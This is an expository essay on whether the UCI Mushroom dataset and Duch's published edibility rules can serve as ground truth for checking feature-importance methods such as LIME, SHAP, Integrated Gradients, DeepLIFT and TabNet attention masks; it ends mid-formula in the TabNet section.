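# The Mushrooms dataset as a test of feature-importance methods: what it can and cannot validate

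## The mushroom data and the problem of checking feature importance

Feature importance is a numerical measure of how much an input feature matters to a prediction, a model or a prediction task. For example, a bank's model might use an applicant's income, age and postcode to make a credit decision. An attribution method gives each of those features an importance score for that decision. Developers use these scores to find faults and biases in a model, and users rely on them to decide whether to trust it. The people who build attribution methods need to check whether the scores are right, and several have used the Mushroom dataset for this. It is a table of 8,124 hypothetical mushrooms, each labelled edible or poisonous.

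Accuracy is easy to check because the data include the correct label for every row, but they don't include the correct importance of a feature such as income. As *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) puts it, "Attributions have no baseline truth." *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) considers the obvious substitutes. A researcher can alter the pixels with the highest scores and measure how far the model's output drops, but the output may drop only because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. A researcher can also measure how much of the score falls inside a box that people drew around the object, but the surroundings can be real evidence too, as a leaf is for a butterfly. Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could separate the effects of altered data, a bad model and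 a bad attribution method, so they argued from axioms instead.

This matters more because the methods often disagree, as *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) points out. Two methods can give conflicting scores for the same model, and without a ground truth to check the scores against, it is hard to say which method did better. The Mushrooms dataset is appealing because it seems easy to tell in advance which features should score high. Short published rules predict its labels almost perfectly, and odor alone gets 98.52% of them right.

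### What is in the table

Jeff Schlimmer used the data in his 1987 doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Irvine, and donated them that April to the university's public collection of datasets, the UCI Machine Learning Repository. The descriptions come from *The Audubon Society Field Guide to North American Mushrooms* (1981). According to the repository's page, *Mushroom* (1987), the rows are hypothetical samples of 23 species of gilled mushrooms from the *Agaricus* and *Lepiota* family, which take up 26 pages of the guide. Delve's *Mushrooms dataset* (1996), an entry in a University of Toronto archive, lists their origin as "artificial".

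Schlimmer turned 23 descriptions into 8,124 rows by an unknown method. Wagner, Heider and Hattab (2021), in *Mushroom data creation, curation, and simulation to support classification tasks*, call the table a product of simulation and note that neither the method nor the intermediate data was ever published. They give 353 rows per species, which can only be an average, since 23 times 353 is 8,119. To build a larger dataset of their own, they listed the values each attribute can take in each species and drew from the lists at random, so a species with a grooved and shiny cap yields some rows with a grooved cap and some with a shiny one. If the 1987 rows were generated similarly, they are variations on the 23 descriptions. The guide also rates edibility by species, not by individual mushroom, so the table's 8,124 labels reflect only 23 separate judgments about what is safe to eat.

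Each row has 22 categorical attributes. They cover the cap (shape, surface, color), whether the flesh bruises, the odor, the gills (attachment, spacing, size, color), the stalk (shape, root, and surface and color above and below the ring), the veil (type, color), the ring (number, type), the color of the spore print that a cap leaves on paper, how the mushrooms cluster, and the habitat. Odor has nine possible values, including almond, spicy, and "none". Only stalk-root has missing values. They affect 2,480 rows, almost a third of the total, according to *Mushroom Database* (1987), the file of notes that accompanies the data. The key lists two values for veil-type, but only "partial" appears in the data, so *New Approach to Clustering Random Attributes* (2024) drops the column before its analysis.

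The label "poisonous" means something closer to "do not eat", because the dataset merges poisonous mushrooms with those of unknown edibility, which the guide does not recommend. The dataset labels 4,208 rows edible (51.8%) and 3,916 poisonous (48.2%).

Hackage's *Mushroom data set* prints two rows as examples in a software library for the Haskell programming language. The first is a poisonous mushroom with a smooth, brown, convex cap that bruises and a pungent odor. Its gills are black, narrow, close together and free of the stalk. The stalk widens, has a root of the type "equal", and is smooth and white both above and below a single hanging ring. The veil is partial and white, the spore print is black, and the mushrooms grow scattered in an urban place. The second row is edible and shares 15 of those 22 values. It differs in having a yellow cap, an almond odor, broad gills, a club-shaped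 root and a brown spore print, and in growing in large numbers on grass. No one could tell from these two rows alone which of the seven differences matters.

### How the methods produce their scores

Researchers have run quite different procedures on the Mushrooms dataset. Below, $f$ is the trained model, $x$ is one mushroom, and $f(x)$ is the model's probability that $x$ is poisonous. The example model is the odor-only rule, which outputs 0 (edible) if the odor is almond, anise or none, and 1 (poisonous) otherwise. It has 98.52% accuracy and ignores the other 21 attributes.

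**LIME.** Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explain one prediction by fitting a simple model around it. LIME makes many altered copies $z$ of the mushroom, runs each through $f$, and gives more weight to copies that stay close to the original. It then fits a linear model $g$ to the results by minimizing

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g),$$

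where $z'$ is a string of zeros and ones that marks which attributes kept their original value, $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ is the weight for closeness at distance $D$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty that keeps the number of features in $g$ small. The coefficients of $g$ are the importance scores. For the odor-only model and the pungent mushroom, the output changes only in copies with a new odor, so odor should get nearly all the weight. The width $\sigma$ is a matter of choice, and a linear $g$ can be a poor likeness where $f$ bends sharply even close to $x$.

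**Integrated Gradients.** The gradient of $f$ is its rate of change when a feature moves slightly, and it seems a natural measure of importance. It fails where the output has leveled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards: at an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the whole reason that the output is 1. Their method adds up gradients along the straight line from a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, to the actual input:

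$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The scores sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness. A black image is a common baseline for photographs, but mushrooms have no equally obvious baseline. The formula also requires numbers, so odor must first be converted to a set of 0/1 columns.

**DeepLIFT.** This method, from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, also compares an input with a reference, but it works backward through a neural network layer by layer. For each unit it takes the difference between the unit's value on the input and its value on the reference, and it divides that difference among the units that feed into it. The contributions $C$ must sum to the change in the output $t$:

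$$\sum_i C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \Delta t.$$

The motivating case is a network that adds two inputs and caps the sum at 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1, so a method that removes one feature at a time gives both a score of zero. DeepLIFT, with both inputs at 0 as the reference, gives each a score of one half. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks with identical outputs for every input can have different DeepLIFT scores, because the scores depend on how each network computes its output.

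**Shapley values (SHAP).** A Shapley value is a feature's average marginal contribution over all orders in which the features can be added. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the average prediction, reveal the mushroom's attributes one at a time, and record how much the expected prediction moves at each step. Averaging over orders gives

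$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f_x(S\cup\{i\})-f_x(S)\bigr],$$

where $F$ is the set of all features and $f_x(S)$ is the expected prediction for someone who knows only the features in $S$. They prove that no other additive scoring satisfies three conditions together. The scores must sum to the prediction, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature whose contribution grows or holds steady when the model changes must not lose importance. With 22 attributes there are more than four million subsets $S$, so in practice programs approximate. One common shortcut treats the features as independent and fills in the unknown ones with values from other rows, whether or not the combination could occur.

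These methods can disagree even when they work as intended. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit, because it is always the smaller on the straight line from baseline to input. In the Shapley calculation, changing either input first leaves the output at 0, and changing the other then raises it to 1, so each gets half the credit when averaged over both orders. They consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result. The simplest version of DeepLIFT also gives all the credit to the smaller input. Shrikumar and colleagues regard this as misleading, because both inputs are relevant to a minimum, and they added a further rule to deal with it.

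**Permutation importance.** Here the score belongs to the model over a whole dataset (global importance) and not to one prediction (local importance). The procedure shuffles one column among the rows, which cuts its link to the label and to the other columns, and measures how much accuracy the model loses:

$$\text{PI}_j = \text{accuracy on the original data} - \text{accuracy with column } j \text{ shuffled}.$$

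The dataset's published counts are enough to calculate permutation importance for the odor-only model. The model classifies 3,796 rows as poisonous, all correctly, and misses 120 poisonous rows. Shuffling the odor column makes its predictions independent of the labels and lowers its expected accuracy to 50.1%. Odor therefore has a permutation importance of about 48 percentage points, and every other attribute has an importance of exactly zero.

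Split-based importance scores a feature by its splits in a decision tree, each of which uses one feature to divide a group of rows in two. A standard method adds up how much the feature's splits reduce the mixture of labels within the groups. Mixture can be measured by Gini impurity, the chance that two random draws from a group have different labels, which is $2p(1-p)$ when a share $p$ of the group is poisonous. The whole mushroom table has an impurity of 0.499. If a tree can separate almond, anise and none from the other odors in one split, the average impurity falls to 0.029, a reduction of 94%. Some programs instead count how often a feature appears in a split. The odor split then counts as 1, the same as a split near the bottom of the tree that sorts out the last eight mushrooms. Both measures are called feature importance, and a bar chart does not always make clear which one it shows.

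**Attention masks.** Some networks carry importance scores within them. TabNet, which Arık and Pfister (2021), in *TabNet*, designed for tables, reaches its output in several steps. At each step $i$ it multiplies the features by a mask $M[i]$, a set of non-negative weights that sum to 1, many of them exactly zero. To get a single score per feature for a given row, they weight each step's mask by a number $\eta[i]$ for how much that step adds to the decision:

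$$M_{\text{agg},j}=\frac{\sum_i \eta[i]\,M_j[i]}{\sum_j\sum_i \eta[i]\,M_j[i]}.$$

A feature with a zero in the mask should contribute nothing at that step. A large mask value is harder to interpret because the processing after the mask is nonlinear. Arık and Pfister note that if it were linear, the value would equal the feature's importance. As it is, the mask shows how much of a feature gets through, which may differ from the feature's effect on the output.

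### Three meanings of "which features matter"

A claim that odor matters most might mean that odor is related to what makes a mushroom poisonous, that odor predicts the label in these data, or that a particular trained model's output depends on odor.

The two example rows are enough to show the difference between what predicts the label, what a model uses, and what makes a mushroom poisonous. Suppose a dataset consists of many copies of each row, and a model has learned to call a mushroom poisonous when its spore print is black. Seven attributes predict the label perfectly: spore print, odor, habitat, cap color, gill size, stalk root and the way the mushrooms cluster. The model uses only the spore print. Habitat does not make the mushroom poisonous, since the urban mushroom would stay poisonous if someone carried it to a meadow. Odor is less clear, because the compound behind a smell might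 be harmful, or the smell might only be a mark of the species. The table has no column for chemistry, so we cannot tell which from the data.

An attribution method can switch between these meanings while keeping the same name. The Shapley value of the spore print for the poisonous mushroom in this small dataset is an example. The average prediction is 0.5 and the model's output is 1, so the attributes' Shapley values must sum to 0.5. Lundberg and Lee's definition averages over the rows that match the known attributes. Any one of the seven attributes is enough to determine the output, so whichever becomes known first gets the full 0.5. Each is equally likely to be first, so each has a Shapley value of one fourteenth. Habitat gets as much as the spore print, though the model never uses habitat. Under the shortcut that treats features as independent, the spore print gets the entire 0.5 and habitat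 gets nothing. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because the definition credits any attribute that carries information about the model's output, while the shortcut credits only those the model computes with.

Features that predict a label without causing it have misled people working with real data. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. They also describe a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out texts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training texts, 99% of them from the atheism group. The high score for "Posting" described the classifier correctly, and the word did predict the label in that collection, but it has nothing to do with atheism. *Classification and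 selection of the main features for the identification of toxicity* selects attributes from the Mushrooms dataset, and a reader could easily make the same mistake and take its list for a finding about poison. Such a selection can establish only which attributes help to reproduce the field guide's labels.

In the mushroom data too, a model can use attributes that accurate prediction doesn't require. The simplest published rules use six attributes, and gill size is not one of them. *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (2014) reports a linear model for the full dataset in which narrow gills have a weight of 0.75 toward "poisonous", almost as much as the 0.79 for a foul odor. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction using Łukasiewicz Logics* (2016) reports a model with 100% accuracy that uses odor, gill size, the stalk surface above the ring, ring type and spore-print color. Of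 these, only odor and spore-print color also appear in the six-attribute rules. An attribution method that gave gill size a high score for either model would differ from the published rules but could still describe the model correctly.

A method can also give a high score to a feature that predicts nothing. Veil-type has the same value in all 8,124 rows of the dataset, so it cannot help distinguish edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. Yet *InterpreTabNet* (2024), an extension of TabNet, reports that veil-type recurs in three of its attention masks for the mushrooms, and the accompanying commentary concludes that it plays a crucial role in making that distinction. The network may well use the column, since a constant can enter its arithmetic like any other number.

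The published edibility rules list attributes that suffice to predict the label, so they are at most a ground truth about the data. LIME, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT are meant to find what a trained model uses. Agreement between a method's scores and the rules can count in the method's favor only if the model being tested relies on the attributes in the rules.

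## The known rule and how far it is a ground truth

Włodzisław Duch, a computer scientist at Nicolaus Copernicus University in Toruń, Poland, contributed the best-known edibility rules in February 1997. In the accompanying letter, which is part of *Mushroom Database*, Duch mentions about ten papers from the previous year that had arrived at "quite complex rules" for the same data. Duch's own are short. A mushroom is poisonous if at least one of four rules applies to it, and edible if none does:

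1. Its odor is something other than almond, anise or none.
2. Its spore print is green.
3. It has no odor, its stalk is scaly below the ring, and its stalk above the ring is any color except brown.
4. Its cap is white and its habitat is leaves.

The rules use six of the 22 attributes. They are ordered from most general to most specific, and each one identifies poisonous mushrooms that the earlier ones missed.

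| Rules in use | Poisonous rows newly caught | Poisonous rows still missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,796 | 120 | 98.52% |
| 1 and 2 | 72 | 48 | 99.41% |
| 1 to 3 | 40 | 8 | 99.90% |
| 1 to 4 | 8 | 0 | 100% |

The rules' arithmetic is correct. OpenML, a website for sharing datasets, lists the number of edible and poisonous rows for every attribute value in its copy of *Mushroom Database*. Rule 1 covers six odors: foul (2,160 rows), fishy (576), spicy (576), pungent (256), creosote (192) and musty (36). All 3,796 of those rows are poisonous. The other 120 poisonous mushrooms have no odor, and neither do 3,408 of the edible ones. Rule 1 therefore gets 8,004 of 8,124 rows right, which is 98.52%. Green spore prints occur in 72 rows, all poisonous. Since rule 2 reduces the misses by exactly 72, every green-spored mushroom must be odorless. The accuracies also rule out false alarms,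 since if rule 3 flagged even one edible mushroom, its accuracy would round to 99.89% instead of the reported 99.90%.

The percentages are cumulative, so the 100% beside rule 4 is the accuracy of all four rules together. Rule 4 uses cap color and habitat to classify only the last eight rows. Green spores alone would identify 72 of the 3,916 poisonous mushrooms, for an accuracy of 52.7%, compared with 51.8% for calling every mushroom edible.

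Rule 3 also uses odor. The data include 208 edible mushrooms with a scaly stalk below the ring, which rule 3 must not classify as poisonous. At most 16 of them have a brown stalk above the ring, because only 16 edible mushrooms in the whole table do. The remaining 192 or more must smell of almond or anise, and rule 3 would misclassify them all without its odor condition. So "no odor" helps identify 40 mushrooms as poisonous, although about 97% of odorless mushrooms are edible.

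Anyone repeating these checks should count the rows first. A teaching copy of *Mushroom Database* at Georgetown University has only 5,644 rows because the 2,480 with a missing stalk root were removed. The KEEL dataset repository also lists 5,644 instances, with 8,124 in brackets. The removed rows are not a random sample, since 71% of them are poisonous. Yet the Georgetown file repeats the error counts and accuracies for the full data, including 120 misses and 98.52% accuracy. With 5,644 rows, 120 misses would give 97.87%, and no whole number of misses would round to 98.52%.

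### The answer for a single mushroom

If a model follows the four rules exactly, one way to check a method's local scores is to compare them with a sufficient reason, a set of attribute values that guarantees the model's output whatever the other attributes are. Sufficient reasons vary a good deal from one mushroom to the next.

If a mushroom has a foul odor, Rule 1 applies, and the model classifies it as poisonous regardless of its cap, gills or stalk.

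An odorless mushroom with a green spore print doesn't meet rule 1 but meets rule 2. The spore print is sufficient for the model to classify the mushroom as poisonous, whatever its odor. A method that ranked odor first for this mushroom would be wrong by this standard, even though odor is the best single predictor in the dataset.

An edible mushroom must match none of the rules. Duch's *Extraction of logical rules and selection of features using neural networks* describes a few rows of the dataset in words. The third is an edible mushroom with a white, bell-shaped cap, an almond odor, a smooth white stalk and a black spore print, growing in meadows. The almond odor rules out rules 1 and 3, and the black spore print rules out rule 2. The white cap meets one of rule 4's two conditions, so only the habitat keeps that rule from applying. The sufficient reason for "edible" therefore consists of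 the odor, spore print and habitat.

Classifying most edible mushrooms takes four attributes. About 81% of edible mushrooms are odorless, which satisfies rule 3's odor condition, so ruling out rule 3 requires the stalk's surface or color. But one attribute is enough to classify at least 97% of the poisonous mushrooms. A single global ranking with odor at the top doesn't show this difference, so a method could match the ranking and still give poor explanations for the edible half of the table.

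These answers also depend on which mushrooms count as possible. All 400 mushrooms in the data that smell of almond are edible, so "almond" is enough to predict the label of any of those rows. The reason for Duch's third mushroom includes spore print and habitat only because the model would classify an almond-scented mushroom as poisonous if it had green spores, or if it had a white cap and grew among leaves, although the data contains neither kind.

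A sufficient reason is a list of attributes, while importance scores are numbers, so getting from one to the other takes a further step. For the same odorless mushroom with green spores, we can calculate Shapley values as Lundberg and Lee define them, using odor and spore print as the only attributes. The probability of "poisonous" starts at 48.2%, the share of poisonous mushrooms in the whole table. If odor is added first, the probability drops to 3.4%, and the spore print then raises it to 100%. If the spore print is added first, the probability rises straight to 100% and odor doesn't change it. Averaged over the two orders, the spore print gets about +74 percentage points and odor about −22. Odor therefore has a sizable negative score, although it was irrelevant to the sufficient reason. Both results follow from the same rules, so the rules alone can't serve as the ground truth for a local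 score.

### Other rules that do as well

Duch's rules came from an analysis of the finished table about a decade after it was made, so they had no part in making the labels. Duch, Adamczak and Grabczewski describe the method in *Extraction of logical rules from training data using backpropagation networks* (1996). They train a neural network with a penalty that pushes each weight toward −1, 0 or 1, remove as many weights as possible, and read logical rules off those that remain. The procedure finds general rules first, then more specific ones, down to rules that cover only a few cases or one. It is a good way to find a short description of a table, but it can't show that no other description fits.

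Duch's letter is a little inconsistent about the strength of its result. It first describes the rules as apparently "the simplest possible", but at the end as the simplest "we have found". The second claim is safer, and the letter gives an alternative to rule 4 that uses a white cap and clustered growth. Both versions catch the last eight poisonous mushrooms without a false alarm, so the data give no reason to prefer one. With the original rule 4, habitat is one of the six relevant attributes. The alternative replaces it with population, which describes how the mushrooms cluster.

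A tutorial from Nicolaus Copernicus University changes more. It keeps rules 1 and 2 and replaces the other two:

- Rule 3 becomes narrow gills with a silky or scaly stalk above the ring.
- Rule 4 becomes narrow gills with clustered growth.

The new set is also 100% accurate and has the same number of rules and conditions as the old one, but it uses only five attributes. Two of its rules use gill size, which none of the letter's four rules use. The model in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction using Łukasiewicz Logics* uses four of the same five attributes, with ring type in place of population. A researcher who took the letter's six attributes as the ground truth would count a high score for gill size as a mistake, while one who used the tutorial's rules would count it as a success.

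Which rule set is "simplest" depends on whether one counts rules or conditions. The tutorial's table of earlier results includes a perfect set of three rules with 24 conditions, while Duch's has four rules with nine conditions. *Logical rules extracted from data* (Duch, 2010) cites a method that produced 300 rules with more than 8,000 conditions and reached only 91% accuracy.

The case for odor and spore print is stronger than for the other attributes. According to the tutorial, rules 1 and 2 turn up even when the algorithm is given only 10% of the data. But this shows stability only within one family of methods, and other algorithms can find different rules. *Probabilistic learning of boolean functions applied to the binary classification problem* (2020) lists several logical expressions learned from the mushroom data, including one that flags any mushroom that bruises and has narrow gills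 and an enlarging stalk. Duch's fourth printed mushroom fits that description. It also has a pungent odor, so rule 1 flags it too, and the two explanations have no attribute in common.

The counts in *Mushroom Database* show that this is common. Buff-colored gills occur in 1,728 rows, all of them poisonous. Only 120 poisonous mushrooms lack a telltale odor, so at least 1,608 of the buff-gilled ones have one. For each of those mushrooms, either odor or gill color alone is enough to predict the label. Gill color appears in neither of Duch's rule sets because it adds almost nothing once rule 1 is applied.

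Finding the same rules repeatedly doesn't make them unique. *Explainable Machine Learning for Categorical and Mixed Data with Lossless Visualization* (2023) ran a rule-learning algorithm called SRG3 ten times, each time holding out a different tenth of the rows. The algorithm found the same four rules every time, with 100% precision and coverage. In a different experiment, limiting it to the 13 attributes that had come up most often changed the result to seven rules, which covered 3,900 of the 3,916 poisonous mushrooms.

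A published rule set is weak evidence that any one of its attributes is necessary, and it is no evidence that an attribute outside the set is unimportant.

### The field guide's warning

According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, the field guide "clearly states that there is no simple rule" for telling whether a mushroom is edible, nothing like "leaflets three, let it be" for poison oak and ivy. Four short rules that classify every row correctly seem to contradict this.

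Duch's rules don't contradict the guide's warning, because the two cover different sets of mushrooms. The warning is for people who may come across any mushroom, while the rules only have to separate 23 species, as the guide describes them, into two groups. The 22 attributes have 118 possible values between them, so there are many ways to divide so few descriptions. A division that works for these 23 species may well fail on another.

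The tutorial reports that the rules also reach 100% in cross-validation, where an algorithm learns from part of the data and predicts the rest. This is weaker evidence if, as seems likely, the 8,124 rows are variations on 23 descriptions, because nearly every held-out mushroom then belongs to a species the algorithm has already seen. A harder test would hold out whole species, but the table has no column for species.

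Wagner and colleagues simulated a dataset covering a wider range of mushrooms, with 173 species from 23 families. They measured how strongly each attribute is associated with the label in both datasets. Odor scored 0.91 in the 1987 data, while none of the attributes they recorded in their own data scored above 0.2. A linear boundary separated edible from poisonous mushrooms in the 1987 data but not in theirs. Like the 1987 data, theirs are simulated, and they ignore most correlations between attributes, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, the ease of the 1987 task seems specific to that dataset.

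The rules would be poor advice even for the mushrooms they describe, unless someone used all four. The tutorial's "safe rule" classifies a mushroom as edible if its odor is almond, anise or none and its spore print isn't green. This rule is 99.41% accurate, but 48 of the 4,256 mushrooms it classifies as edible are poisonous, or about one in 89.

The rules can still be used to check feature importance, even if they fail for mushrooms in the wild, because they only need to hold for the data the model learned from.

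### Approximate reasons from a random forest

Sufficient reasons can also come from a trained model instead of the data. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Explaining Random Forests using Bipolar Argumentation and Markov Networks (Technical Report)*, look for them in random forests, models in which many decision trees vote on the answer. Exact reasons are hard to compute for a forest, so they also accept reasons that hold most of the time. For a set of feature values $v$ and a class $y$,

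$$P(y \mid v)=\delta \ \text{ makes } v \ \delta\text{-sufficient for } y, \qquad P(v \mid y)=\delta \ \text{ makes } v \ \delta\text{-necessary for } y.$$

For example, a foul odor would be 0.99-sufficient for "poisonous" if the forest classified 99% of foul-smelling inputs as poisonous. Potyka and colleagues estimate these probabilities by generating random inputs, running them through the forest, discarding those on which the trees tie, and counting the rest.

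On the mushroom data, they used 10,000 random inputs, of which about 97.5% gave a clear vote. A foul odor was 0.99-sufficient for "poisonous", and the absence of a foul odor was 0.98-necessary for "edible". This agrees with Duch's first rule but covers only one of the six bad odors. These probabilities describe how one forest responds to inputs, not the labels in the table.

Potyka and colleagues, however, create their inputs by drawing each feature value uniformly at random, not by taking rows from the table. A foul odor appeared in 4,982 samples, about half. If odor were a single feature with nine possible values, it should have appeared in about a ninth. This makes sense if foul odor is a separate yes-or-no column, drawn independently of the other odors, in which case a sampled mushroom can smell both foul and of almond.

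With this sampling, only 1,380 of the roughly 9,750 usable samples came out as edible, so the forest classifies about 86% of random inputs as poisonous even when no feature is specified. The 0.99 for a foul odor is clearly higher than that. Some of the two-feature reasons are much less convincing. A bell-shaped cap with close gills is 0.90-sufficient for "poisonous", but so is a cap that is neither bell-shaped nor fibrous, and each estimate rests on just 98 samples. In the data, only 48 of the 452 bell-capped mushrooms are poisonous, and Duch's third mushroom, which has a bell-shaped cap and close gills, is edible.

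The forest and the table differ most clearly on gill color. No edible mushroom in the data has buff gills, so in the table "gills not buff" is 1.00-necessary for "edible". For the forest it was only 0.76-necessary, because about a quarter of the random inputs that the forest classified as edible had buff gills. The 0.76 is a fair estimate of how this forest treats those inputs, but it would be marked as an error if the table were taken as the ground truth.

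## How the test was run for Global Attribution Mapping and TabNet

Ibrahim and colleagues compared their scores with the importances in a second model, while Arık and Pfister relied on the fact that odor alone predicts more than 98.5% of the labels. These are the two main tests of feature importance on the mushroom data, and neither used Duch's rules as its standard. Arık and Pfister took their comparison figures from the earlier paper. They cited those scores, which Ibrahim and colleagues had presented as a success, as low compared with their own.

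### Grouping the explanations

LIME, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT each explain one prediction at a time, and averaging their explanations can mislead. If a model classifies half of the mushrooms by odor and the other half by spore print, the average gives each attribute 50%, which is wrong for every mushroom. Ibrahim and colleagues designed Global Attribution Mapping (GAM) to avoid this. It sorts the explanations into groups and shows each group's size and one typical explanation.

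GAM first turns the scores $a_i$ for each mushroom into importance shares:

$$\text{share}_i=\frac{|a_i|}{\sum_j |a_j|}.$$

Taking absolute values removes the direction of each score. For the odorless mushroom with green spores, the Shapley values were about +74 percentage points for the spore print and −22 for odor. GAM would convert these to shares of 77% and 23%. Odor then looks like a modest reason for the prediction "poisonous", although it counted against that prediction.

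The next step measures how much two explanations differ. For the mushrooms, Ibrahim and colleagues used a weighted form of Spearman's rank distance:

$$d(\pi,\sigma)=\sum_i \pi_w(i)\,\sigma_w(i)\,\bigl(\pi(i)-\sigma(i)\bigr)^2,$$

where $\pi(i)$ and $\sigma(i)$ are the ranks of attribute $i$ in the two explanations, and $\pi_w(i)$ and $\sigma_w(i)$ are its shares. Suppose one explanation gives odor 50%, spore print 30% and habitat 20%, and another swaps the first two figures. The distance is 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30. If odor has 70% in both and the other two attributes swap shares of 20% and 10%, the distance is only 0.04. GAM can also use a distance that compares the order of every pair of attributes, but this takes longer to compute when there are many features and samples.

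Finally, the K-medoids clustering algorithm groups the explanations. It picks a few at random as representatives and assigns each of the others to the nearest one. It then replaces each representative with the group member that has the smallest total distance to the rest, and repeats these two steps. The final representative, or medoid, is the explanation of one actual mushroom, and the group's bar chart shows its shares.

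The shares in such a chart may be far from the group's average. The distance between two explanations is zero whenever their attributes come in the same order, even if odor has a 90% share in one and a 40% share in the other. GAM can therefore put both in the same group and choose either as the medoid. This matters little to a reader who only wants the order of the attributes, but it does matter for Arık and Pfister's later comparison, which used the shares.

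### The mushroom experiment

Ibrahim and colleagues tested GAM on the mushroom data, artificial data and a dataset of iris flowers, and also ran user studies. For the mushroom test, they trained a network with two hidden layers on 4,784 mushrooms and held out 2,392 for validation. The dataset's other 948 rows are unaccounted for. They one-hot encoded the attributes as 0/1 columns and used dropout, which switches off random units during training. The network reached a validation accuracy of about 99%. They wanted an accurate model so that its errors would not distort the explanations.

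An accuracy of about 99% is weak evidence of which attributes the network used. Odor alone gives 98.52% accuracy, so the network might have relied almost entirely on odor, or on a mixture of other attributes that overlap with it. Dropout can favor the mixture, because a network that draws on several redundant features is less affected when some of its units are turned off.

The researchers then ran DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and LIME on 1,000 mushrooms and used GAM to form three groups for each method. For DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, which also need a baseline, they chose one for which the network's output was close to even between the two classes.

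With DeepLIFT, odor, habitat and spore-print color ranked among the top five attributes in all three groups. Spore-print color came first in two groups, which contained 303 and 241 mushrooms, together 54% of the sample. Odor came first in the remaining group of 456. On average, eight of the top ten attributes were the same across the groups.

Integrated Gradients also placed odor and spore-print color in the top five. Habitat, population and stalk shape were often in the top five too, with population there for 74% of the mushrooms. On average, the groups shared seven of their top ten attributes. With LIME, the top five included odor, spore-print color, population and gill color.

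The mushrooms for which DeepLIFT ranked odor first may be largely those with one of the six odors that occur only in poisonous mushrooms, with spore-print color ranked first for the rest. Ibrahim and colleagues don't discuss this explanation, but the group sizes fit it. In the whole dataset, 3,796 of the 8,124 mushrooms have one of these odors, so a random sample of 1,000 should contain about 467 of them, close to the 456 for which odor came first. Groups that follow the classes are plausible, since the three groups in their iris experiment matched the three species almost exactly. But the match in size may be a coincidence. GAM records which mushrooms belong to each group, so anyone who repeats the experiment could check this by counting the odors.

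Duch's rules support the high scores for odor and spore-print color in these results, but habitat has only a minor role in the rules and gill color has none. This comparison matters only if the network follows the rules, which Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test.

### XGBoost as the standard

Ibrahim and colleagues instead compared the scores with feature importances from XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. On average, seven of the top ten attributes in GAM's explanations were also in XGBoost's top ten. Odor, spore-print color, population, gill color and stalk root were among the most important. The XGBoost importances were closest to the shares from LIME.

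They call these importances each feature's "F1 score", a name that normally refers to a measure of a classifier's accuracy. They probably mean the "F score", which is how XGBoost's own charts label its default importance, the number of splits that use a feature. This count can understate the importance of odor, because a tree may need only one or two splits on it near the top.

It is also unclear why a correct explanation of the neural network should match XGBoost. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that two models that perform equally well can learn different feature interactions, but they still take the agreement as evidence that the explanations "effectively uncover associations among features and the classification task". The agreement gives some support to this claim about the data, since two quite different models led to similar lists. It is weaker evidence that the methods describe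 the network correctly, because a method that ignored the network and scored each attribute by its association with the label might match XGBoost just as well. Two top-ten lists drawn from only 22 attributes will also overlap by chance.

Later work suggests that the caveat about equally good models deserves more weight than it got. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four kinds of tree model and a logistic regression, a linear model for predicting a class, on 24 datasets, including the mushroom data. The study then calculated SHAP scores for each model, using only the rows on which all five made the same prediction. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the two models' feature rankings had a Spearman correlation below 0.5, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree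 model and the linear one. In a further experiment, the average was 0.51 between a neural network and a tree model, the kind of comparison that Ibrahim and colleagues made.

These figures probably overstate the effect of the model. Thackshanaramana used one algorithm to calculate SHAP scores for the trees and another for the linear model, so some of the disagreement may come from the calculation. When LIME replaced SHAP on five datasets, the gap between tree–tree and tree–linear agreement shrank from 0.26 to 0.08, though LIME's own linear approximation may also reduce the differences. In a control experiment, pairs of XGBoost models trained with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, but the paired models were probably identical, because XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling of rows or columns. The results are also averages over many datasets, and the mushroom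 data could behave differently. Still, the mushroom data have so many redundant features that two accurate models could easily rely on different ones.

### TabNet's 43 percent

Arık and Pfister used the mushroom data to check TabNet's attention masks. TabNet classified every mushroom in the test set correctly. Arık and Pfister argued that odor should have high importance because it predicts the label so well on its own. TabNet gave odor 43% of the total importance. They contrasted this with the "less than 30%" that LIME, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT gave it, according to the 2019 experiment.

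The 43% comes from combining the masks of several decision steps. In the mushroom experiment there were three steps, each of which produced eight numbers that contributed to the final decision. TabNet weights each step's mask by the sum of the positive numbers among these:

$$\eta[i]=\sum_{c=1}^{8}\max\bigl(0,\,d_c[i]\bigr),$$

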